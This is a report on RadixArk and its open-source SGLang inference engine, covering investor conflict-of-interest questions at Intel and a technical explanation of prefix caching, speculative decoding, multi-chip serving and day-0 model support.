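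Intel has faced questions about this kind of overlap before. Reuters' *Intel pursued deals that boosted CEO Lip-Bu Tan's fortune, sources say* (2025) found that Intel had pursued at least three deals that would benefit Tan financially. One involved Rivos, a chip startup that Tan chaired while running Intel. Meta wanted to buy Rivos, Intel then made its own offer, and Meta raised its bid. Some sources put the final package at about $4 billion, twice the valuation Rivos had been seeking from investors.

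Calcalist's *Intel's CEO faces conflict questions over startup holdings*, a fuller copy of the same investigation, describes Intel's safeguards. Tan may not attend or vote in board or venture-arm meetings that decide on deals in which he has a conflict. If he steps aside from a venture-arm decision, it passes to the chief financial officer, who reports to him. Two corporate governance experts told Reuters that the arrangement raised red flags. One of them, Daniel Taylor of the Wharton School, also said Intel shouldn't have to give up good investments because its chief executive is well connected. Intel says that its board's audit committee reviews such transactions and that Tan's network is valuable to the company.

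Intel's written policy may not require a review of the RadixArk collaboration. According to the proxy statement, the policy covers transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest. Barring additional facts, it exempts a transaction if the executive's only connection to the other company is a stake of less than 10% and the amount does not exceed the greater of $1 million or 2% of that company's revenue. Tan's stake is not public. RadixArk's investors together probably own 25% to 30%, so he and his funds would need at least a third of that to reach 10%, which is unlikely because two other firms led the round. If Intel is contributing engineering work and paying RadixArk little or nothing, the deal could easily fall below the policy's dollar limits.

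The same proxy statement describes four unnamed companies in which both Intel and Tan's funds had invested. In April 2026, Reuters reporters Dastin and Cherney identified them as EPIC Microsystems, 3D Glass Solutions, OPAQUE Systems and the AI chip company SambaNova. RadixArk was not among them, but Intel filed the document in March, before the November announcement. Intel told the reporters that overlap among long-time investors is to be expected in specialised industries.

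RadixArk has also publicly supported another company close to Tan, SambaNova, which he chairs. On 8 April 2026, Intel (2026) announced a joint system design with SambaNova. RadixArk co-founder Banghua Zhu praised the design for combining different kinds of chips, in an accompanying endorsement that StorageNewsletter reproduces. Less than a month later, RadixArk named Tan as an investor. Zhu may well have praised the design anyway, since RadixArk usually argues that customers should be free to mix hardware. But readers of the endorsement would have benefited from knowing about the connection.

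Intel had sufficient commercial reasons for the November collaboration, and none of this shows that Tan arranged it or that Intel would have refused it under another chief executive. Google signed a similar partnership with RadixArk in July, and neither Google nor its chief executive is a listed investor. Intel, whose earlier attempts to enter the AI chip market failed according to one of Reuters' sources, needs good software support at least as much as Google does. Still, Tan gains personally if Intel's work makes RadixArk more valuable, and Intel could easily have disclosed this in its announcement.

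### Can SGLang stay neutral?

SGLang is useful to customers partly because it is not tied to one supplier's chips. RadixArk, which employs some of SGLang's main developers, now has three chip suppliers and the heads of two more as shareholders. One of these shareholders might press RadixArk to work on their chips first, or ask for performance comparisons that make those chips look good.

The usual reply is that SGLang's code is open, so if AMD thought the project was neglecting its chips, it could write the missing code and submit it. If the maintainers rejected the code unfairly, that would be easy to spot in the public record of changes, and AMD could still publish its own version.

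This is a good reply to the fear that RadixArk will block a competitor's chips, but it does less to stop the company from giving some chips priority. A supplier whose code waits weeks for review is at a disadvantage even if the maintainers eventually accept all of it. Developers also usually need early access to a new model or chip to support it on its release day, and an open licence does not determine who gets that access. The licence also does not oblige RadixArk to treat all chips equally in the products it plans to sell.

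The mix of shareholders also provides some protection against bias. NVIDIA and AMD compete directly, so each has a reason to object if RadixArk favours the other. Accel and Spark want as many customers as possible, and Zhou and Fang cite SGLang's support for "virtually every" hardware provider as one of its strengths, so deliberate bias would damage what the investors paid for. A gradual tilt towards the most popular chips is more likely. It could happen without any pressure from shareholders, because developers spend most of their time on the hardware that most of their users have.

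## How SGLang reuses computation between requests

RadixAttention, the method behind RadixArk's name, lets SGLang avoid repeating prefill work. Many requests begin with the same text. For example, a customer service assistant puts the same instructions in front of every question, and a chatbot resends the whole conversation with each new message. SGLang keeps a request's KV cache (its stored keys and values) after the answer is complete so that later requests that begin with the same text can reuse it. In 2023, most engines deleted the cache at that point and computed it again if the same text came back.

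This works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 6,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same in both, so the model can use a stored copy instead of computing them again.

### The size of a KV cache

The memory that a stored text occupies is easy to calculate:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

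The 2 is there because every token has both a key and a value. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each with its own way of comparing tokens, and the head dimension is how many numbers one key or value contains. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 megabytes. The cache for a 10,000-token document takes about 3.3 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold the caches for 24 such documents if it held nothing else, not even the model. An engine that keeps old caches therefore has to avoid storing the cache for the same text twice and constantly delete caches to free memory.

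### Storing prefixes in a tree

SGLang tracks stored text in a radix tree, a structure in which texts that begin the same way share a branch and split where they diverge. One branch can represent thousands of tokens, which keeps the tree small. The tree is kept in the server's ordinary memory and records where the keys and values are in GPU memory.

Suppose an online shop's assistant receives three requests. All three start with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. The first two continue with a 4,000-token refund policy and the third with a 3,000-token delivery policy. Each ends with a different 100-token question and gets a 300-token answer.

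When the first request arrives, the tree is empty, so SGLang computes all 6,100 prompt tokens. It then stores the prompt and the answer as a single branch of 6,400 tokens. It keeps the answer because the customer's next message will include it as part of the conversation. For the second request, SGLang follows that branch from the beginning and finds that the first 6,000 tokens match. It splits the branch at that point and computes only the 100 tokens of the new question. The third request matches only the instructions, so SGLang splits the branch again after 2,000 tokens and computes the remaining 3,100. The tree now looks like this:

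- Instructions (2,000 tokens)
  - Refund policy (4,000 tokens)
    - First question and answer (400 tokens)
    - Second question and answer (400 tokens)
  - Delivery policy (3,000 tokens)
    - Third question and answer (400 tokens)

The usual measure of success is the cache hit rate, the share of prompt tokens that the engine finds in the cache. Here it is 8,000 out of 17,300, or 46%. The tree also saves memory, because it holds 10,200 tokens where three separate copies would hold 18,200. For the 80-layer model above, that is 3.3 gigabytes instead of 6.0.

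### What to delete and whom to serve first

When memory runs out, SGLang deletes the least recently used leaf, which is a branch with nothing below it, such as one of the three questions above. Deleting leaves first keeps shared text, such as the instructions, in memory longer, because it can't become a leaf until everything below it is gone. SGLang also counts the running requests using each branch and doesn't delete a branch until its count is zero. Stored text and running requests share memory, so if enough requests are waiting, SGLang deletes all the stored text to run a larger batch.

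The order of requests also matters. Suppose there is room for one 6,000-token document but not two, and ten requests arrive, alternating between documents A and B. If SGLang served them in order of arrival, it would delete one document to make room for the other each time and compute 60,000 document tokens in total. Serving the five requests about A and then the five about B would require computing only 12,000.

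SGLang's scheduler therefore picks the waiting requests with the longest stored prefix first. The *SGLang* paper proves that this order is the best possible for a fixed batch of requests, provided the cache can hold at least the longest one. The engine must compute every distinct stretch of text at least once, so the combined length of the branches is the least work it can do. Longest-match-first finishes everything below one branch before moving to the next. The branch stays in use throughout, so the engine never deletes it early and computes it exactly once. This gives a ceiling on the hit rate:

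best hit rate = 1 − (combined length of all distinct prompt branches ÷ total prompt tokens)

In the shop example that is 1 − 9,300 ÷ 17,300, which is the same 46%.

Live traffic doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, because new requests keep arriving and nobody knows in advance how long the answers will be. In the paper's experiments, the scheduler still averaged 96% of the best possible cache hit rate. The rule can also leave a request that shares nothing with the cache waiting indefinitely while better matches are served first, a fairness problem the paper leaves to future work.

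### How much work reuse saves

Consider 100 requests that share 6,000 tokens and add 400 each:

- Without reuse: 100 × 6,400 = 640,000 prefill tokens
- With reuse: 6,000 + 100 × 400 = 46,000 prefill tokens

That is 93% less prefill, assuming SGLang has stored the shared text before the other 99 requests begin. If all 100 reached an empty cache at once, the engine could compute the same text several times. When a program splits one prompt into parallel copies, SGLang's programming language avoids this by sending the shared part first.

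Reuse does not reduce decode work, because the model still has to generate every token of every answer and read the keys and values of the shared text at each step. The overall gain therefore depends heavily on the length of the answers. The table uses the speeds given earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model (15,000 tokens a second in prefill and 3,000 in decode) and assumes that the chip finishes one stage before starting the other.

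| Length of each answer | Total time without reuse | Total time with reuse | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 44 seconds | 4 seconds | 10.7 times |
| 300 tokens | 53 seconds | 13 seconds | 4.0 times |
| 3,000 tokens | 143 seconds | 103 seconds | 1.4 times |

Reuse saves about 40 seconds in every row, but that matters much less when decode takes 100 seconds. The table omits two smaller effects. Sharing one copy of the text frees memory for a larger batch, which raises decode throughput. But the model must compare each request's 400 new tokens with the 6,000 stored ones, which takes more computation than processing 400 tokens alone. Reuse helps most when agents resend a long history and then write a short command, and does almost nothing when a model reasons at length about a short question.

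### The original experiments

The *SGLang* paper tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, mostly on NVIDIA's A10G, a chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. It compared SGLang with vLLM and with Guidance and LMQL, two other systems for programming language models. SGLang had up to 6.4 times the throughput of these systems and up to 3.7 times lower latency. In the January 2024 announcement, Zheng and colleagues had reported a throughput gain of up to five times.

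Many of the workloads suited reuse well. In one, the model answered multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by the same five worked examples, and wrote only one token per answer. Others replayed the recorded steps of AI agents, explored several lines of reasoning from one starting point, or answered questions about retrieved documents. Hit rates ranged from 50% to 99%. In two tests of four-turn chats, SGLang was noticeably faster than its rivals when answers were 4 to 8 tokens long, but there was almost no speed-up when they were 256 to 512 tokens long.

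RadixAttention produced only some of the gains. SGLang also ran independent parts of a program in parallel and used a faster method for generating text in a fixed format such as JSON, which raised throughput by a factor of 1.6 in a test of that feature. Performance fell when the developers switched off any one of the tree, the scheduling rule or the parallelism.

SGLang's developers tested against an older version of vLLM, 0.2.5, because vLLM had already adopted part of RadixAttention as an optional experimental feature, according to a footnote. This is a sensible way to measure the benefit of reuse, but the 6.4 figure doesn't measure SGLang's lead over the best vLLM available at the time, or how the two engines compare in 2026.

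The paper's figures from Chatbot Arena are a more convincing guide to ordinary use, because they come from a month of real conversations. The hit rate was 52.4% for the image-reading model LLaVA-NeXT-34B and 74.1% for Vicuna-33B. The matches came from standard instructions, popular example images and earlier turns of the same chats. For Vicuna, reuse cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.7 on average. But traffic was light, so requests competed little for memory.

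### What rival engines do now

vLLM now reuses prefixes too, but with a different bookkeeping method. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, the engine cuts text into blocks of fixed size and computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each one. The hash covers the block's own tokens and the hash of the previous block, so two blocks match only if everything before them matches as well. vLLM can therefore find the longest stored prefix by looking up one hash after another, without a tree.

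vLLM reuses only complete blocks. With blocks of four tokens, a request that shares ten tokens with an earlier one can reuse eight. With blocks of 16, at most 15 shared tokens can't be reused, which is trivial when the shared text is 6,000 tokens long. vLLM also deletes the least recently used blocks first, and when a request finishes, it queues the end of the text for deletion before the beginning. This has much the same effect as SGLang's rule of deleting leaves first.

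According to vLLM's documentation, most open-source engines now use prefix caching, as do OpenAI and Anthropic in their public services. A stored prefix is only useful if the next request goes to the server that has it. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which spreads requests across many servers, uses a radix tree to record which server holds which text. The *SGLang* paper had proposed something similar.

On the day RadixArk launched, SiliconANGLE contrasted SGLang's cache reuse with models that it said usually clear the cache after every prompt. That was a fair description of most engines in 2023 but not in May 2026. SGLang's RadixAttention was an early and influential form of prefix reuse, but prefix reuse alone no longer gives SGLang much of an advantage. Sharing caches between users also raises privacy questions, because an unusually quick reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

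### Where reuse fails

In the simplest case where reuse fails, every prompt differs from the others starting at the first word. Checking for shared text still takes very little time. The *SGLang* paper reports that tree management took 0.2 seconds of a 74.3-second run in a test without any shared text. SGLang can therefore leave the feature on by default.

A small change near the start of a prompt can prevent SGLang from reusing most of the computation. Suppose an application inserts the current time after the first 20 tokens of a 6,000-token prompt. When the time changes, SGLang can reuse the computation for only those 20 tokens, because every later token's keys and values depend on the time, even if the rest of the wording is identical. Putting the time at the end avoids this. Other researchers have tried reusing passages from the middle of a prompt, but one such method, PromptCache, lowers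 accuracy by up to 43%, according to the paper.

Lack of memory is harder to fix. LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025) notes that hit rates fall as conversations get longer and the number of users grows, because most of the old text no longer fits on the GPU. HiCache, an addition to SGLang, moves that text to the server's ordinary memory and then to external storage, so that SGLang can fetch it later. Text held only on the GPU also disappears when the engine restarts, according to TechRadar's *'The GPU never reads the same text twice'*, which covers one of several competing products that save it to disk.

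Extra storage can increase throughput greatly. In LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), 48 simulated users each held a 60-round conversation with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four NVIDIA H200 chips, adding 4,096 tokens per round. By the end, the conversations totaled almost 12 million tokens. With GPU memory alone, the system processed 9,400 input tokens a second, including those it reused. Server memory raised this to 14,300, and 500 gibibytes of external storage raised it to 145,500, with a hit rate near 98%. But each answer was only 16 tokens long, so the test consisted almost entirely of prefill, and ordinary chats would gain much less.

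Deleting the least recently used text can also cause problems when an agent waits for a slow program to finish, because the engine may delete the agent's history just before the agent needs it again. SGLang now lets applications label each request with a session, and it first deletes text that belongs to no active session. In runs of software engineering agents on the model Qwen3.5-397B, the share of prompt tokens found in GPU memory rose from about 5% to 34% at a batch size of 32. The wait for the first token fell by only 13.5%, probably in part because the old setup already kept much of the text missing from GPU memory in server memory. LMSYS changed the cache software and the deletion rule together, so it's unclear from this test how much the rule contributed.

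### Models whose state cannot be cut

The hardest case comes from a change in the models themselves. Many new open-weight models are hybrids, which combine ordinary attention layers with linear-attention layers. A linear-attention layer has no growing list of keys and values. It has a single block of numbers of fixed size, the recurrent state, and updates it with every token:

new state = old state, partly faded or erased + contribution of the new token

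This saves a great deal of memory on long texts, but the engine can't reverse the update to recover an earlier state. An ordinary KV cache keeps separate entries for each token, so the engine can reuse the entries for whatever opening portion two requests share. If a new request shares only the first 6,000 tokens of a stored 6,400-token text, the engine can't use the recurrent state saved at the end, because that state also reflects the last 400 tokens.

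Qwen3.8, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, is an extreme example. It has 2.4 trillion parameters and 92 layers, 69 of which use linear attention. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* describes how SGLang handles the model. For each request, SGLang manages the KV cache of the 23 ordinary layers, the recurrent states of the other 69, and a short window of recent inputs that those 69 layers also need. As it processes a prompt or generates an answer, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the recurrent state and the window at a particular token. Because the model overwrites the state it continues from, SGLang gives each new request its own copy of the checkpoint.

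SGLang still walks down the radix tree to match tokens, but a request can now reuse computation only up to the deepest matching point where every kind of layer has a valid stored state. If two requests share 12,000 tokens and the last usable checkpoint is at 8,192, the engine must recompute the last 3,808.

SGLang saves one checkpoint every 8,192 tokens by default, according to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). This could eliminate the entire saving in the earlier example, where the 100 requests share only 6,000 tokens. Unless the engine happened to save a checkpoint within those 6,000, it would have to process all 640,000 prefill tokens.

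More frequent checkpoints would help, but each one is large. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small relative of Qwen3.8, Liu and colleagues put one checkpoint at about 49 mebibytes and the KV cache at 32 kibibytes per token, so a checkpoint takes as much room as the cache for roughly 1,500 tokens. The table compares different checkpoint intervals, and its last column assumes that requests diverge at random points.

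| Tokens between checkpoints | Checkpoint storage per token | Compared with the KV cache | Shared tokens recomputed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6 KiB | 0.2 times | about 4,100 |
| 1,024 | 49 KiB | 1.5 times | about 510 |
| 64 | 784 KiB | 24.5 times | about 32 |

Researchers noticed this problem well before Qwen3.8. *Marconi* (2024) calculated that, with frequent checkpoints, a single 10,000-token text would take up 17.4 gigabytes in a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters.

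Simple conversations lose less because each new message extends the whole of the earlier text, so processing can start from a checkpoint near the end of that text. The losses are greatest when many requests branch off from the middle of a shared text, as when several agents start from the same instructions and documents.

For hybrid models, the skill of SGLang's developers probably matters more than RadixAttention itself. Any competent team can now build basic prefix caching, but each new hybrid design complicates it in a different way, so supporting these models is better evidence of the team's value than an algorithm from 2023. LMSYS explained in July 2026 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also has layers whose state the model overwrites. SGLang supported Qwen3.8 on its release day, after RadixArk's staff had worked with engineers from Qwen, NVIDIA and AMD.

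Engines might be able to avoid checkpoints because the update rule gradually reduces the influence of old tokens on the state. An engine can therefore approximate the state at any point by replaying only the most recent text. *Tail-Replay* (2026) proposed this in August, and in September Liu and colleagues tested a version built into SGLang. When requests branched from shared text, this version cut the median wait for the first token by 15% to 70% and needed at most about half the extra storage of SGLang's default checkpoints. When conversations continued without branching, it was no faster than SGLang's existing method.

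The drawback of replay is that the model no longer works from exactly the state it would otherwise have had. Two Qwen models kept more than 99% of their normal scores on tests of long documents, but OLMo-Hybrid-7B kept only 91.4% on one of the two test sets. Operators would need to check each model before using replay, which they don't have to do with ordinary prefix caching.

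## How SGLang runs large models across many chips

The largest open models are too big for one chip. DeepSeek-V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. NVIDIA's GB300 has more memory than most AI chips, but it holds only 288 gigabytes. SGLang therefore has to divide both the model and the work among many chips. It combines several techniques, each of which helps only under certain conditions. Rival engines use most of them too.

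### Continuous batching

The simplest way to batch requests is to start a group and admit no others until all have finished. Suppose four requests need answers of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The batch runs for 1,000 steps and has room for 4,000 tokens but produces only 1,600, which wastes 60% of the capacity.

With continuous batching, the scheduler forms a new batch at every step, so a request leaves as soon as its answer is complete and the next one in the queue takes its place. *AgentReplay* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this batching method as part of any modern engine.

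Each new request needs prefill before it can join the batch, and decoding pauses in the meantime. SGLang can cut a long prompt into pieces and run decode steps between them, but someone has to choose how often to run those steps. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro in which some chips kept processing prompts while answers on other chips waited. Forcing decode steps in between raised output throughput by 141% and cut the longest pauses between tokens by 97%. But the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds, so a user with a short question would have been worse off.

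### Speculative decoding

Decoding for a few users leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle, so checking five tokens takes hardly longer than producing one. Speculative decoding uses this idle capacity. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The engine keeps the guesses before the first one the large model rejects, then adds one token from the large model.

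This doesn't have to change the quality of the answers. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the engine always accepts the token when p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p ÷ q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft model underestimated, weighting each by the size of the underestimate. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* notes that this rule reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly.

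Let a be the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token, and k the number drafted. A check always yields one token. It yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on:

expected tokens per check = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is (1 − 0.328) / 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens per read of the large model's parameters.

| Chance of acceptance | 2 tokens drafted | 4 tokens drafted | 8 tokens drafted |
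|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 3.36 | 4.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 4.10 | 6.13 |

Long drafts are only worthwhile when the guesses are good. The formula also assumes the same chance for every guess, although later ones usually do worse because they build on earlier guesses. And the real gain is smaller, since drafting and checking take time:

speed-up = expected tokens per check ÷ (1 + extra time, as a share of a normal step)

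If the extra work adds 40% to each step, 3.4 tokens per check makes decoding 2.4 times as fast.

The extra time grows with the number of users. With 64 requests and four guesses each, the large model must process 320 tokens per step, which is more than the roughly 240 at which arithmetic becomes the limit on the TPU v5e chip in the earlier example. In mixture-of-experts models, which use different parameters for different tokens, checking several tokens at once can also force the chip to read parameters that a single token would not have needed (Patel, Quilici and Shan, *InferenceX v2*, 2026).

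In July 2026, SGLang added a partial remedy called DSpark, a method that DeepSeek helped develop. Its draft model also estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted, and SGLang checks only the guesses that seem worth the computation. In LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026), SGLang checked an average of 5.2 tokens at a time on school mathematics problems but 2.9 on poetry, which is harder to predict. The method made little difference for a single user and helped most with large batches.

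### What DFlash and Spec V2 changed

Earlier draft models, such as EAGLE-3, generate their guesses one at a time, so a longer draft takes longer to produce. DFlash, which NVIDIA says came from researchers at UC San Diego in February 2026, produces a block of guesses in parallel. It also gives every layer of the draft model the large model's internal representation of the text, so the draft model doesn't have to interpret the text from scratch.

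LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) compares EAGLE-3 and DFlash on Qwen3-4B. On school mathematics problems, both averaged 4.2 tokens per check, but EAGLE-3 made the model 2.1 times as fast and DFlash made it 3.3 times as fast. By the formula above, the extra work took about as long as a normal step with EAGLE-3, but only about 27% as long with DFlash. Most of DFlash's advantage in this test therefore came from faster drafting rather than better guesses.

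Spec V2 is the part of SGLang that runs these methods. Between steps, the server's CPU has to remove finished requests and reserve memory for the next tokens, and in the old version the GPU often waited for it. Spec V2 has the CPU do this work while the GPU is computing. Spec V2 raised throughput on one NVIDIA B200 from about 11,400 to 15,300 tokens a second for DFlash on Qwen3-8B with 32 simultaneous requests.

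In June, LMSYS reported that the two together ran the much larger Qwen3.5-397B more than 4.3 times as fast as without speculation, and 1.5 times as fast as with the model's built-in drafting. The test used best-case conditions, with eight B200 chips handling one programming request at a time. In programming tasks, the next token is often easy to guess. DFlash beat the built-in method in every test up to 32 simultaneous requests. But DFlash also runs in vLLM, so any lead it gives SGLang depends on how well SGLang's developers implement it.

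### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip, and when both run on the same chips, each long prompt interrupts other users' answers. An operator can instead split the work between two groups of machines. The first computes the KV cache for every prompt and sends it over the network to the second, which generates the answer.

The transfer takes little time for recent models. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) puts the cache of DeepSeek-R1 at 35,136 bytes per token, so a 128,000-token prompt produces about 4.5 gigabytes. A network link that carries 50 gigabytes a second can transfer that in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 8.6 seconds for the fastest prefill of such a prompt in LMSYS's tests.

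Patel and colleagues found that on NVIDIA chips, separation produced more tokens per chip at almost every speed per user. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only with large batches, which they blame on poorly optimised software. Separation can waste chips if traffic changes. An operator who planned for long prompts and short answers will have idle prefill machines when users start asking for long answers.

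It also creates new ways to get wrong answers. When the two groups divide the model differently, the engine has to split each cache and put the pieces back in the right places. Quilici and colleagues describe a test in which SGLang had to find a fact in a shared text of 127,500 tokens. It answered correctly 2 times out of 128 because pieces of the cache had ended up in the wrong positions, an error that a speed test alone would not have revealed. After a fix, it got all 128 right.

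### Splitting a mixture-of-experts model

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. There are two main ways to spread such a model over several chips. In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every expert, and the chips combine their partial results at each layer. In expert parallelism, every chip holds some whole experts. The engine sends each token's data to the chips that hold the experts picked for it, then collects the results.

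Expert parallelism helps because each chip reads fewer parameters. Patel and colleagues use the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has about 670 billion parameters. If an operator spreads one copy of the model over 32 chips, each chip reads about 21 billion parameters, compared with about 84 billion if every eight chips run a separate copy.

Running a model across many chips creates a lot of traffic between them. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack in which 72 chips exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second each, compared with 50 to 100 gigabytes a second between ordinary servers. When each user received 60 tokens a second, a chip in the rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens a second per user, the rack had almost no advantage, because batches at that speed are so small that eight chips can handle them.

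Small batches also spread unevenly over the experts, so some chips sit idle while the rest wait for the busiest one. Tensor parallelism avoids this because it gives every chip an equal share of the work. In Quilici's tests of MiniMax M3 with coding agents, none of the best configurations used expert parallelism for decoding, probably because there were too few simultaneous requests to keep all the experts busy.

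### Lower-precision numbers

Decode speed depends mainly on how many bytes the chip must read, so storing each number in fewer bits makes decoding faster. DeepSeek-R1's parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 670 at 8 bits and 335 at 4 bits. The saved memory can hold more requests, and storing the KV cache at 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the amount of text that fits in the same space.

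LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) measured throughput at two levels of precision, using prompts of 2,000 tokens. With 8-bit experts and 16-bit attention, each chip processed 18,471 input tokens or produced 9,087 output tokens a second. With 4-bit experts and 8-bit attention, these figures rose to 26,156 and 13,386, gains of 42% and 47%.

Rounding the numbers this coarsely can make answers worse. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored only slightly lower at 4 bits than at 8 on a set of school mathematics problems, but they warn that these problems are too easy to show much. The chip must also support 4-bit numbers. AMD's MI355X does, and it performed decently with them on a single server, but it fell well behind NVIDIA's chips when the test also used separate machines for prefill.

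### Moving cached data to cheaper memory

HiCache keeps the cache for old text in server memory or external storage once the GPU is full. This helps when loading the cache is faster than computing it again. The 4.5-gigabyte cache from the earlier example takes 8.6 seconds to compute during prefill, but it loads in about 0.1 seconds at 50 gigabytes a second, or 0.9 seconds from a disk that reads 5 gigabytes a second.

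The extra memory helps little if the text already fits on the GPU. Quilici and colleagues tested vLLM's equivalent of HiCache with recorded sessions of coding agents. On B300 chips with 384 sessions at once, the engine found 91% of the text in GPU memory and only about 1% more in server memory. On B200 chips, which hold half as much cached text, it found 73% in GPU memory and almost 20% in server memory with 196 sessions. Since server memory usually also keeps a copy of everything on the GPU, the researchers suggest making it at least 1.5 times as large as the GPU's cache. But relying on server memory too much can cause long waits, which became unreasonable on the older H200 as the number of users grew.

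SGLang can also move parts of the cache to server memory while a running request is still using them. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 use only a small part of the earlier text at each step, so the cache for the rest can stay in server memory until a step needs it. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) reports that this raised throughput by up to three times with inputs of 200,000 tokens.

### SGLang as a layer between model and chip

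SGLang can support many chips because only part of it depends on the hardware. The upper part accepts requests, forms batches and keeps track of the radix tree, and is largely the same on every chip. The lower part consists of kernels, which are small programs that do the arithmetic on a particular chip, and code that moves data between chips. To support a new chip, developers mainly need to write this lower part.

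The TPU version that RadixArk and Google presented in July 2026 works this way. The SGLang project had already announced a first version, SGL-JAX, in October 2025. It uses Google's JAX library and runs models such as Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. LMSYS said RadixArk would add another version, SGL-torchtpu, later in 2026 for PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers use. The planned features include HiCache, speculative decoding and all the main ways of splitting a model. The announcement gives no speeds, so it doesn't show how SGLang on a TPU compares with SGLang on a GPU.

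Software that runs on a chip may not run well on it. In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B with SGLang on NVIDIA and AMD chips. At 90 tokens a second per user, the NVIDIA chips performed more than 20 times better. Some of the fastest kernels work on only one maker's chips. For Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, SGLang's developers used an attention kernel that runs only on NVIDIA hardware and had to build a more general replacement for AMD.

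### What day-0 support takes

An engine may need only a new configuration file to run a model with a familiar design, but DeepSeek-V4, which DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026, needed much more. Each of its layers reads the last 128 tokens in full, plus compressed summaries of older text. Each summary covers either 4 or 128 tokens, depending on the layer. In the 4-token layers, the model reads only the 512 most relevant summaries at each step.

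As with Qwen3.8, ordinary prefix caching is not enough, because SGLang has to manage three kinds of cache and the summaries that are still incomplete. The developers kept one radix tree based on the original token positions and mapped each position to the places where its data is stored. This lets SGLang delete a token's detailed data once the token is more than 128 tokens old but keep the summaries for other requests to reuse.

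The developers also had to write new kernels. In a text of a million tokens, choosing the best 512 summaries means searching through about 250,000. A simple method took more than 100 microseconds, longer than the attention calculation that followed. The developers cut this to about 15 microseconds. They also adapted SGLang to V4's 4-bit experts and built-in speculative decoding, and to several ways of splitting the model, while the Miles developers worked on training.

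Nobody can do all this in a day, so the developers must have had the design before the public did. LMSYS thanks DeepSeek for its collaboration and RadixArk for the chips and engineering support. Early access is an advantage for RadixArk, but other engines have it too. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that SGLang and vLLM both worked on NVIDIA chips as soon as the model came out.

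NVIDIA's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, did not. One of its kernels was written for models whose internal lists have 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro's have 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers removed the error message without fixing the kernel, and for more than a week the engine ran but produced corrupted text under its default settings. Shan and colleagues eventually wrote the fix.

LMSYS also listed AMD chips among the supported hardware on release day. Shan and colleagues got SGLang to run V4 Pro on AMD's MI355X, but each user received only 1 to 2 tokens a second, too slow to be usable. AMD's engineers then raised throughput from 20 tokens a second per chip to 2,256 in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. Throughput also improved on NVIDIA's GB300, where SGLang had worked well from the beginning. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports a rise from about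 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip between April and June, the later figure with speculative decoding. Day-0 support lets customers try a model immediately, but those who want to run it cheaply may do better to wait a few weeks.

The work also has to start again with each new model design. DeepSeek-V4.1, which SGLang supported in September, compresses pairs of tokens in many of its layers and shares the results between layers, as LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) explains. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists further releases up to ERNIE-5.5-Flash in November.

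### The 25-fold result

LMSYS's *Unlocking 25x Inference Performance with SGLang on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (February 2026) reported that SGLang ran DeepSeek-R1 up to 25 times faster on the GB300 NVL72 than on the H200. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's public InferenceX benchmark. It compares chips rather than inference engines, so it is not evidence that SGLang is faster than vLLM.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. LMSYS measured the H200 at 50 tokens a second per user, a speed at which it can serve only small batches. LMSYS acknowledges that the H200 does far better when users can wait. The GB300 system also used 4-bit numbers, for which the H200 has no dedicated hardware. So the 25-fold figure applies to a service that needs quick answers, but not to one that processes documents overnight.

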